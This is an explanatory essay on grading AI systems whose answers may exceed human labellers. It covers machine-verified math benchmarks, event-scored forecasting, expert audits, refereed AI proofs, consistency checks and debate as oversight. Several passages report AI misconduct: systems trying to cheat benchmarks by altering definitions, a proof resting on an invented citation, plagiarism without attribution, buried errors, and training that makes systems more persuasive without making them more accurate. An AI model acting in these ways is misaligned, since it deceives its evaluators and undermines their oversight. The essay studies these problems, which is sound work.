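True answers can also test the assumptions of Xu and colleagues. The second assumption is the hardest to check, because the labellers' mistakes that a system repeats are hidden among the items where it agrees with them. If the labellers' combined answer is wrong on 5% of the items, a random sample of 400 items would contain only about 20 mistakes.

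Comparing the system with the labellers directly may take less work. As in the comparison of a model with its answer key, only disagreements matter, so the researcher needs true answers for just a random sample of them. This method requires neither of Xu and colleagues' assumptions. The agreement figures are still useful because they show how common the disagreements are, and so how large the difference in accuracy could be.

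If the assumptions pass such a check, Xu and colleagues' method certifies that a system is better than the average labeller. It cannot certify that a system is better than the labellers' combined answer, because that answer is the answer key and a system can at best match it. If five labellers are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, a certified system that is right 95% of the time would still be wrong more than five times as often as their majority vote.

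## When can events or machine checks do the grading?

Agreement among labellers cannot reveal a mistake they all make, so the true answers have to come from somewhere else. Sometimes a program can test an answer without comparing it with a person's, and sometimes a later event settles the question, such as the end of a game or a patient's diagnosis. Either way, a system can be marked correct on a question that every expert got wrong.

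Many answers are much easier to check than to find, so a program can grade answers that nobody knew in advance. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 may take dozens of trial divisions, but checking 83 and 97 takes one multiplication, which even someone who couldn't have found them can do. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) call this difference the generator-verifier gap in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*.

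### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about polynomial maps, which move every point in space using formulas built from addition and multiplication. Nothing can undo a map that sends two different points to the same place. The Jacobian determinant is a number calculated from the map's slopes at a point. Where it is not zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two points to the same place, and another polynomial map can undo it.

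In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, crediting the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to it. The map sends the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these three coordinates:

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Anyone who doubts it has two facts to check. The first is that two points go to the same place. The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0), since every term except the first *z* vanishes. For the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), *xy* is −3/2, and the coordinates are

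−13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

−3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

Second, the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. At the point (0, 0, 0), only the terms *z*, *y* and 2*x* have any slope, and the determinant is −2. Elsewhere many more terms appear, but a computer algebra program can confirm that they all cancel, leaving −2.

The check does not depend on any expert's opinion of the answer, or on whether the map came from a famous mathematician, an AI or a lucky guess. With AlphaGo's move 37, by contrast, people had to infer the move's quality from the strength of the player.

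Finding the map was much harder. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, points out that the determinant of such a map could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them have to be zero. The three polynomials that make up the map have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. He thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed.

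In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked both facts with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step. They also proved that the counterexample works in every higher dimension, where the map can leave the extra coordinates unchanged. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

### Formulas and objects that nobody had found

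Wang and colleagues built HorizonMath, a test of 113 problems of this kind, most of them unsolved. Some ask for an arrangement that beats the best published one, such as a denser packing of points, or for an object that nobody has found. A program measures the arrangement or checks each property the object must have.

Most of the problems ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can only approximate. One gives an integral equal to about 1.77425, and the grading program accepts a formula if it matches the integral's value to 20 decimal digits, or to as many digits as are reliable. A match is unlikely to be a coincidence, though it does not prove the formula right. If a system tried a million unrelated formulas, the chance that any would match 20 digits by accident is about one in a hundred trillion.

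A more realistic danger is that a system constructs a formula to fit the digits. HorizonMath guards against this by showing the system at most five significant figures and using an AI model to check each formula for hidden constants and forbidden operations. A system that can run code could still calculate more digits from the integral itself, so the result depends partly on the AI model's inspection. Wang and colleagues call the accepted formulas high-confidence conjectures until someone proves them.

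Most of the leading models tested scored below 10%. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each found three solutions that settle open questions or improve on the best published results.

FrontierMath: Open Problems is separate from the original FrontierMath, whose answer keys contained many errors. It had 50 problems at the end of July 2026, each with its own checking program. One was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. A computer can quickly compare all 222,778 pairs of rows, but it cannot try all 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid.

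In August 2026, Epoch AI provisionally marked the matrix problem as solved by AI after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and Claude. The checking program can confirm that the grid is right, but not how much of the idea came from Claude. One solver of another problem, in algebra, thought it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch AI now has a "human + AI" label for solutions that AI was essential to but did not find alone.

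Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* roughly estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that its programs could accept. A program can confirm that an object has the right properties, but it cannot confirm that no such object exists. A perfect system might therefore pass on only 60% of the problems, even if the programs never made a mistake. If an AI proves that an object does not exist and mathematicians accept the proof, Epoch AI will still mark the problem as solved by AI, but people will have done the grading.

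### Checking proofs instead of objects

Most open problems in mathematics need a proof and can't be settled by finding a single object. One example is the first problem on a well-known list by Paul Erdős. It concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest of *n* such numbers can never be less than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

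Refuting this conjecture requires showing that suitable sets of numbers exist for every fraction, however small. A single set isn't enough. The set 3, 5, 6, 7 shows only that the fraction is at most 7/16, and a better set would lower that limit without reaching zero. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has now proved that suitable sets exist for every fraction, but its proof doesn't indicate how large they must be, so a program that tests individual sets would have had nothing to test.

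Adamczewski and Bloom therefore require complete proofs in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, selected those he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open. These became 68 conjectures, all unsettled when the benchmark was made in August 2026. If a person had solved any of them, the solution would have merited a paper in a high-level journal.

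Solvers must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result does not depend on whether the argument is elegant or the conclusion plausible. A solver can prove either the conjecture or its negation, so false conjectures are also solvable unless Lean's axioms cannot settle them.

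A system under test might try to cheat, for example by changing a definition so that the conjecture becomes trivial. A program called Comparator checks the submission against a trusted copy and accepts it only if the statement and every definition behind it are identical. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms, so a system cannot assume the result. It also rechecks the whole proof with the kernel in a separate, clean copy of Lean, which defeats any tampering with the copy that the system used. Neither copy of Lean has access to the internet.

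| | HorizonMath | FrontierMath: Open Problems | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 113 | 50 | 68 |
| What the solver submits | A formula or an object | An object or an algorithm | A proof or disproof |
| What checks it | Numerical comparison or a test of properties | A program written for each problem | Lean |
| What acceptance establishes | Proof for objects, strong evidence for formulas | Proof or strong evidence, depending on the problem | Proof |
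| Can the program accept a proof that no solution exists? | No | No, but mathematicians can | Yes |

Adamczewski and Bloom criticise the other two benchmarks for leaving out most of research mathematics, accepting evidence short of proof and including problems that may be unsolvable. They also distrust checking programs written specially for each problem. Epoch AI removed two problems from Open Problems in July 2026 because the programs for checking them could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. Adamczewski works at Epoch AI and Bloom is on the editorial board of Open Problems, so they are partly criticising work they are connected to.

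The criticism about evidence does not apply to every problem. A grid that passes the Hadamard test is a Hadamard matrix, and a Lean proof would not make that more certain. Requiring Lean can also make a solution much longer. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an AI's solution to another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet put into Lean. A system could solve one of the 68 problems and still score nothing because it ran out of money while writing the solution in Lean.

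### From two problems to seventeen

Each of five AI models got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68 (3%). Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 settled none.

GPT-6 Astra disproved a conjecture about colouring networks for $218 and proved one about prime factors for $247. It also disproved Erdős's 1931 conjecture in the same run, but this did not count because it turned out to have cost $405. The researchers had measured Astra's spending at an older model's lower prices, since Astra's own prices were not yet public.

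The researchers then ran more attempts, some with larger budgets. Counting the official run, GPT-6 Astra disproved the network conjecture in all six attempts and proved the prime-factor conjecture in all four, so its two successes in the official run were not luck. The scores of zero are less certain, because a model with a 50% chance of solving each of these two problems would miss both in a single run a quarter of the time.

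GPT-6 Astra solved five of the problems across all its attempts, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It also made 172 complete attempts on 56 of the other problems and solved none of them.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October. This count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it can't be compared with the 3%. Many of the solutions came from a large collection of results that OpenAI published on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

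The size of that collection means little without the number of failures. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 open problems and that the release covered 372 of them. The model completely solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%, so it completely solved roughly 6% of the problems it tried. If OpenAI had published only the solutions, nobody could have told whether the model solves nearly everything or fails more than nine times in ten.

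### Letting the future decide

Machine checks work mainly in mathematics and computing, but later events can grade predictions about almost anything. A hurricane forecast, for example, predicts where the centre of the storm will be at set times. Its error at each time is the distance between the predicted and actual positions. The US National Hurricane Center measures its own forecasts this way, and anyone can do the same for an AI model's forecasts.

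Grading still involves some human judgment, because specialists reconstruct the storm's path afterwards from satellite images and other observations. But the uncertainty in that path is usually small compared with the errors of a forecast made several days ahead. Forecasters also consult computer models before they issue the official forecast, so an AI model that does better has outperformed people who had help from machines.

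One storm can supply dozens of forecasts, but they are not independent tests. If a model gets the winds steering the storm wrong, its forecasts are likely to be wrong in the same direction for days. An average Atlantic season has about 14 named storms, so even a large advantage in one season could be partly due to the kind of storms that formed.

Contests on political or economic events have the further difficulty that forecasters usually give probabilities. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast was not necessarily bad. The usual solution is to score many forecasts by a rule such as the Brier score, (*q* − *o*)², where *q* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event's real probability is *p*, the expected score is

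*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The forecaster controls only the second term, which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. If the real probability is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21 and a forecast of 90% has one of 0.25, so exaggerating worsens the expected score.

Other scoring rules can reward forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. Suppose the score were the distance between the forecast *q* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), with lower scores being better. A forecaster who believed an event had a 70% chance would expect to score 0.42 by forecasting 70% and 0.30 by forecasting 100%. The organisers also have to fix the rule before the events occur. Otherwise they could choose, from several reasonable rules, the one that puts their favourite ahead.

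Even a fair scoring rule needs many resolved questions to separate two good forecasters. Suppose every event in a contest has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while the other always says 60%. With 50 independent questions, the worse forecaster would finish ahead about 22% of the time. The contest would need roughly 660 questions to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. Questions about the same election or war tend to have related outcomes, so a contest made up of them would need even more.

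### Events turned into questions

An event supplies a fact, but someone still has to turn it into a question. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used AI to turn 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into 17,429 forecasting questions. Some ask whether an advance will happen by a certain date, and others ask which of four approaches will achieve it.

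GPT-5.4 chose the right approach 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was right only 49.1% of the time about whether an advance would happen, and none of the other five models did much better than a coin toss. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models are poor at judging which advances will occur. These comparisons are with chance, so they don't show whether people would have done better.

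The yes-or-no result may also depend less on predicting the future than it seems. GPT-5.4 scored 50.3% on questions about advances made before its training data ended, hardly better than its score on later ones. This may be partly because of how the questions were written, since a "yes" question describes something researchers reported and a "no" question can be an altered version of the same report.

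For example, one question was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain kind of drug improves opioid pain relief in mice without worsening side effects. The answer was yes, and the published experiment settles it. Another question was whether they would find a drug with the same chemical preference that did not improve pain relief. The answer key lists "no", but the experiment does not rule out that another laboratory found such a drug, so that answer depends partly on an assumption.

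An AI reviewer removed questions it rated as unclear or badly supported. People then checked a sample of 200 events and found that 93.7% of the yes-or-no questions it had kept were sound. If the faulty ones have wrong answers, a perfect forecaster would score only about 94%, even though the answer key comes from events.

### What people still have to supply

People decide what to test. Bloom describes his selection as very personal, and seven of his problems are about Sidon sets, a favourite topic of his and of Erdős's. A high score on his selection would show less about mathematics as a whole than the same score on a wider one.

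They also have to state each problem correctly. Another of the 68 problems asks for a whole number *n* above 24 such that no smaller number, added to the count of its own divisors, comes to more than *n* + 2. If the Lean version had left out "above 24", the number 2 would be a solution, because the only smaller number is 1, which has one divisor, and 1 + 1 is less than 4. Lean would accept this proof because it is correct, but it wouldn't solve the original problem.

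Fifty of the 68 statements come from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. When Epoch AI announced the benchmark, it said that mistakes were possible and that it was looking for more expert reviewers. Similarly, 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release came with complete Lean proofs, but Leech and colleagues noted four days later that nobody had confirmed the Lean statements matched the original problems.

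Sometimes the original problem has no single correct translation. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI worked on an Erdős problem about the density of a set of numbers, roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to it. Mathematicians define density in several ways. The AI disproved the conjecture under one definition and proved it under another, and the conjecture remains open under a third. Lean could check both proofs, but a person had to decide which one answered Erdős's question.

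Software tests raise the same difficulty more often, because few software tasks have a complete mathematical statement. Suppose a website must refuse negative ages, and the test checks for the message "Age must be positive". A program that refuses them with the message "Please enter a valid age" does the task but fails the test. Even a perfect programmer can lose points on such tests, as on an exam with a faulty answer key, and a system that has learned the test writers' usual wording can score higher.

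Tests can also pass incorrect programs. A program meant to refuse all negative numbers might refuse −1 but accept −2, and it will pass if −1 is the only negative number tested. Lean avoids this because a proof covers every case, not just the ones a test writer thought of.

Lean and other proof checkers also do not assess citations or clarity, which mathematicians care about. First Proof (2026), in which experts grade AI proofs written in ordinary language, asked its reviewers to judge both, as well as correctness. They found adequate citations in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions.

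### What does solving an open problem show?

A correct solution to an open problem goes beyond all earlier published work on it, which for the Jacobian conjecture spans more than eighty years. It is a stronger result than a high score on an answer key written by experts, because no expert knew the answer.

An AI's solution to an open problem is more impressive if people had tried hard to find one. Bloom has criticised earlier uses of the Erdős problems as a benchmark because many of the problems AI solved were obscure, and the solutions were simple variations on well-known methods. He regards a few of the solutions as turning points, including the one to a famous conjecture about distances between points in a plane, on which mathematicians had published many papers. He chose the 68 problems to be more like these few.

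Solving open problems does not show that a system is better than mathematicians across the field, because people score 0% on open problems by definition. Suppose a field has 100 problems, of which people have solved 90. A system working alone can solve 50 of those 90 and 2 of the other 10. People lead 90 to 52 overall, but on a test of only the 10 open problems, the system scores 20% and people score 0%. The same kind of bias arises in medicine when only the cases an AI flags get further tests.

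A fairer comparison would give people and systems the same problems, which neither had seen, and the same amount of time. It would still measure only how well they solve problems someone else has posed. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, finding the right intermediate statements to prove is often much harder than proving them.

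## Can experts judge answers they could not have produced?

Programs can check only some kinds of answer, and later events may take years to settle a question. For most other work, someone has to read the answer and decide whether it is right, and that person may recognise a correct answer they could not have found. For example, a lawyer who overlooked an important ruling can still read it when a colleague points it out.

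Judging an answer that comes with reasons is a different task from producing an answer. When labellers write an answer key in advance, any mistake in it counts against a system that gives a better answer. An expert who sees the system's evidence can notice the mistake and give credit for the better answer. The expert is deciding a question of fact, so the verdict can be wrong, unlike a rater's preference for one report over another.

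### Auditing the key before scoring anyone

AI systems now write long research reports that draw on many scientific papers, and a single sentence can take hours to check. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked doctoral students to check such reports in their own specialties, including public health and control theory. The students had published in these areas, proposed the research questions themselves, and chosen the reports they felt most confident checking.

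The researchers hid 143 test claims among the sentences. They had planted an error, usually a small one, in 120 of them. For example, one report said that about one in 1,000 soil bacteria carries an antibiotic resistance gene, and the altered version said one in 300. The other 23 were narrow claims that the researchers had confirmed against the cited source. The students knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

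Working alone, the specialists were right on 60.8% of the test claims. Someone who marked every claim "unsupported" would have scored 84%. The specialists made 56 mistakes, and only 23 of the claims were true, so they must have accepted at least 33 of the 120 planted errors.

Huang and colleagues then used a procedure they call audit-then-score. Each entry in the answer key records a verdict and the reason for it. An AI system checks every claim, and where it disagrees with the key, it must submit its evidence. An expert compares that evidence with the recorded reason and changes the key if the AI's case is stronger. The researchers score the AI against the key only after these revisions.

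The specialists went through three audits, each with a stronger AI. The key's accuracy on the test claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. A published breakdown of the specialists' decisions, whose totals match the first audit, gives these numbers when converted to claims:

| Before the audit | Test claims | Key right after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist and AI both right | 64 | 64 |
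| Specialist wrong, AI right | 40 | 32 |
| Specialist right, AI wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 143 | 115 |

The specialists and the AI disagreed on 63 claims. The specialists settled 51 of these correctly, but would have got only 40 right by always siding with the AI. The audited key was therefore more accurate than the specialists alone or the AI alone, which was right on about 73% of the claims. This is good evidence that people can recognise right answers they had missed.

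The audit did not correct the 16 claims that both had got wrong, because it reviewed only disagreements. Benchmark audits that look only at a model's misses also overlook the errors that the model shares with the answer key. A stronger AI can expose some of these shared errors later. After the third audit only 13 entries were still wrong, so at least three of the 16 had been corrected by then.

### How much of the improvement came from judging?

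The rise from 60.8% to 90.9% combines several effects. The specialists received evidence that an AI had found, and they reviewed the same claims up to four times. No comparison group rechecked its claims without an AI, so the study can't show how much of the rise a second look alone would have produced.

The AIs also improved between audits. If an AI is nearly always right, an auditor who accepts everything it proposes will produce an accurate key. This is becoming more realistic. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested AI systems that look for errors in policy research papers. The share of errors the best system detected rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months.

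The cases where the AI is wrong are a better test of the auditor. In the first audit, the specialists resisted the AI in 19 of 23 such cases. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 95%.

Planting errors has the advantage that no expert has to judge which claims are false. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the mistakes AI systems make. Errors were also far more common among the hidden claims than in the rest of the test set. Specialists eventually judged 84% of the hidden claims unsupported, compared with 27% of the others. Specialists who became more suspicious would therefore have done better on the hidden claims while wrongly rejecting more of the others, so the 90.9% is not an estimate of the whole key's accuracy.

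The full set of 944 claims took more than 400 hours of expert work, or about 25 minutes a claim. The three audits took about a third of the specialists' time, because fewer claims were in dispute each time.

### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

Mathematicians have long judged arguments they did not write. First Proof tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. Its first round, in February 2026, was not formally graded, and the Harvard Mathematics Department reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Daniel Litt says the models together solved perhaps eight of the ten problems but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

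In the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), four AI systems had 24 hours to work on ten problems without human help. They produced 39 submissions, because a technical failure left one system without an answer to one problem. Thirty expert referees met for two days to read the proofs, which were labelled with random animal names. Two or three referees read each proof and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions or deserving rejection.

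Seventeen submissions received one of the two passing grades, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing submission. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem about stretching one four-dimensional box onto another.

Comparing the submissions with the contributors' own solutions would not have worked. One problem asked for a description of what certain numbers in algebra count. Three systems each gave a different correct description, and none matched the contributors'. Another system solved a problem about a heat equation with random disturbances by a new route, proving a stronger intermediate result than the contributors had. All three referees rated its proof essentially flawless.

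Even the contributors had only a partial answer to a third problem, which was to find the probabilities for which a certain inequality holds. They suspected that it holds up to 1/3 but had proved it only up to 10⁻⁴⁶. One system proved it for a different set of values, including a family that seems to be new. The referees had to decide how complete an answer needed to be, and they accepted the proof with minor revisions.

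These results show that experts can follow unfamiliar arguments, but not that they can judge mathematics beyond human reach. People had already solved each problem at least in part, with proofs of at most eight pages.

The referees' verdicts also have no independent check. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test for AI graders based on the referees' reports. The test excludes one system whose proofs were full of errors and includes only proofs on which the referees agreed, 13 flawed and 3 correct. The three strongest systems had received 16 passing grades in total, so the referees seem to have disagreed about most of the proofs that passed, perhaps only about whether they needed small corrections.

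In the third round, held in October 2026, the best of five systems solved nine of ten new problems, and First Proof reports that at least one system solved each problem. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against combining the two rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed. A wrong proof could now lose points, while a blank answer or one presented as partial scored zero for correctness.

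### What referees add, and what they cost

A proof checker such as Lean is more reliable than referees at checking whether a formal proof is correct, and it can handle proofs that no panel could read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives its reported length as 17 million lines of Lean. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), several independently written checkers accepted it within a day, without journal refereeing.

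Referees can also tell whether an incomplete proof is a day's work from completion or hopeless, while a checker rejects it in either case. For a problem about graphs and operator algebras in First Proof's second round, one referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to repair a submission whose approach was sound.

Referees also noticed when a system took someone else's ideas. Three systems solved a problem about paper Möbius bands by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. Two of them never cited his paper, although one had copied parts of it almost line by line.

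Judging these answers takes a lot of expert time. If all thirty referees worked both days, they spent about a day and a half of referee time on each submission. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced its ten submissions for $117 in total, and five of them passed. In the third round, GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cost $36.

Experts can't keep up with this output with the same care. Of the 372 results OpenAI released in October 2026, about 216 lacked a complete Lean proof. At the second round's pace, refereeing them would take more than 300 days of expert work. Leech and colleagues counted three proofs withdrawn and 14 repaired within four days of the release.

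### Finding mistakes without knowing the answer

Gorbett and colleagues used pairs of opposite claims to expose errors without knowing which claim was true. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr had already applied the same idea to chess, forecasting and legal judgments in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), where they looked for contradictions between a system's answers to related questions.

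In chess, swapping the left and right sides of the board doesn't change who is winning, as long as neither player can still castle. Suppose an engine gives White a 70% chance of winning in one position and 40% in its mirror image. The true chance is the same in both, so at least one estimate must be wrong by 15 percentage points or more. A person can detect this error without knowing which estimate is wrong or playing chess as well as the engine. Fluri and colleagues found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations to equivalent positions.

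Researchers found similar contradictions elsewhere. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get worse in some years, although a record can only stand or improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to his criminal record. The bail check is only as sound as the legal principle it relies on, that a worse criminal record should not help a defendant.

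A system can pass every consistency check and still be wrong. A chess engine that rated every position as even would never contradict itself on mirror-image positions. Failing a check does not show that a system is worse than people, since people contradict themselves too. To compare them, researchers would have to give both the same checks.

Consistency may still help predict accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) measured contradictions by the profit a gambler could make from them. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance to an event and also to its not happening, a gambler can sell it a bet on each for 60 cents, pay out one dollar whatever happens, and keep 20 cents. Forecasters with fewer such contradictions tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. This relationship might not hold if developers trained their systems to be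 consistent, because a system can learn to avoid contradictions without getting better at forecasting.

### How a weak judge can check a stronger mind

Computer scientists have proved that a checker can sometimes verify claims that it could never have worked out alone. For example, a colour-blind person has two balls that look identical to them, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. To test this, the colour-blind person hides the balls, secretly decides whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

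This is an interactive proof, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. The checker doesn't have to trust the prover, because its unpredictable questions would expose a false claim. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a fast checker can verify the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long solving it takes.

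Most questions people care about don't have the exact form that these proofs require. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a counterpart for human judges, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides who has made the better case. The hope is that a debater can expose a lie by pointing to one flaw that the judge can check.

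Suppose a debater claims to know the total of 1,024 receipts. The judge asks for the total of each half and confirms that the two add up to the claim. If the claim is false, at least one of the half totals must also be wrong, and the opponent says which. The debater then splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds only one receipt is left, and the judge can catch the false total by reading it, without adding up 1,024 numbers.

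The method works only if the honest debater can find the false half each time. In experiments with human debaters, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found in 2020 that a dishonest debater could build a long argument whose flaw neither side could locate. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proved that a modified form of debate avoids this problem, but only under assumptions that real arguments may not satisfy.

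Experiments with human judges have mostly been encouraging. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories they had not read. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people who had read the story, compared with 74% after talking to one adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with AI debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

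The debaters' advantage in these tests was that they could read and quote the story. It is less clear that debate helps when their only advantage is being more capable than the judge. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, used weaker AI models as judges. Debate helped the judges answer questions about a text they could not see. On other tasks, such as mathematics, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone.

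### When the wrong answer is the convincing one

People sometimes approve wrong answers because the answers are fluent, detailed or confident. First Proof's referees repeatedly found that AI proofs were very careful in the routine steps but hasty in the hardest one, which can make a proof look more rigorous than it is. One system derived its result from an invented theorem that it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's contributor. The theorem was essentially the result the system was supposed to prove. All three referees noticed, but someone who did not know the paper might have accepted the citation. Scientific American reports that models also bury crucial mistakes in tedious calculations, where readers easily miss them.

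If developers reward a system whenever people approve its answers, the system can learn to be more convincing without being right more often. In experiments published in 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that this kind of training made human evaluators more likely to approve wrong answers.

If experts approve some wrong answers, a persuasive system can rank above a more accurate one. Suppose experts approve 95% of each system's right answers. The first system is right 70% of the time, and experts approve 20% of its wrong answers, so they approve 72.5% of its answers overall. The second is right only 60% of the time but is more persuasive, so experts approve 50% of its wrong answers and 77% of all its answers.

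Researchers can measure this effect by giving experts answers the researchers know are wrong, as Huang and colleagues did, and counting how many the experts approve. The result applies only to the kind of argument the experts saw. The specialists in *DeepFact* rejected 19 of 23 wrong arguments, but those arguments came from AI systems that were trying to be right, so the result does not show how the specialists would do against a system that had learned to win approval.
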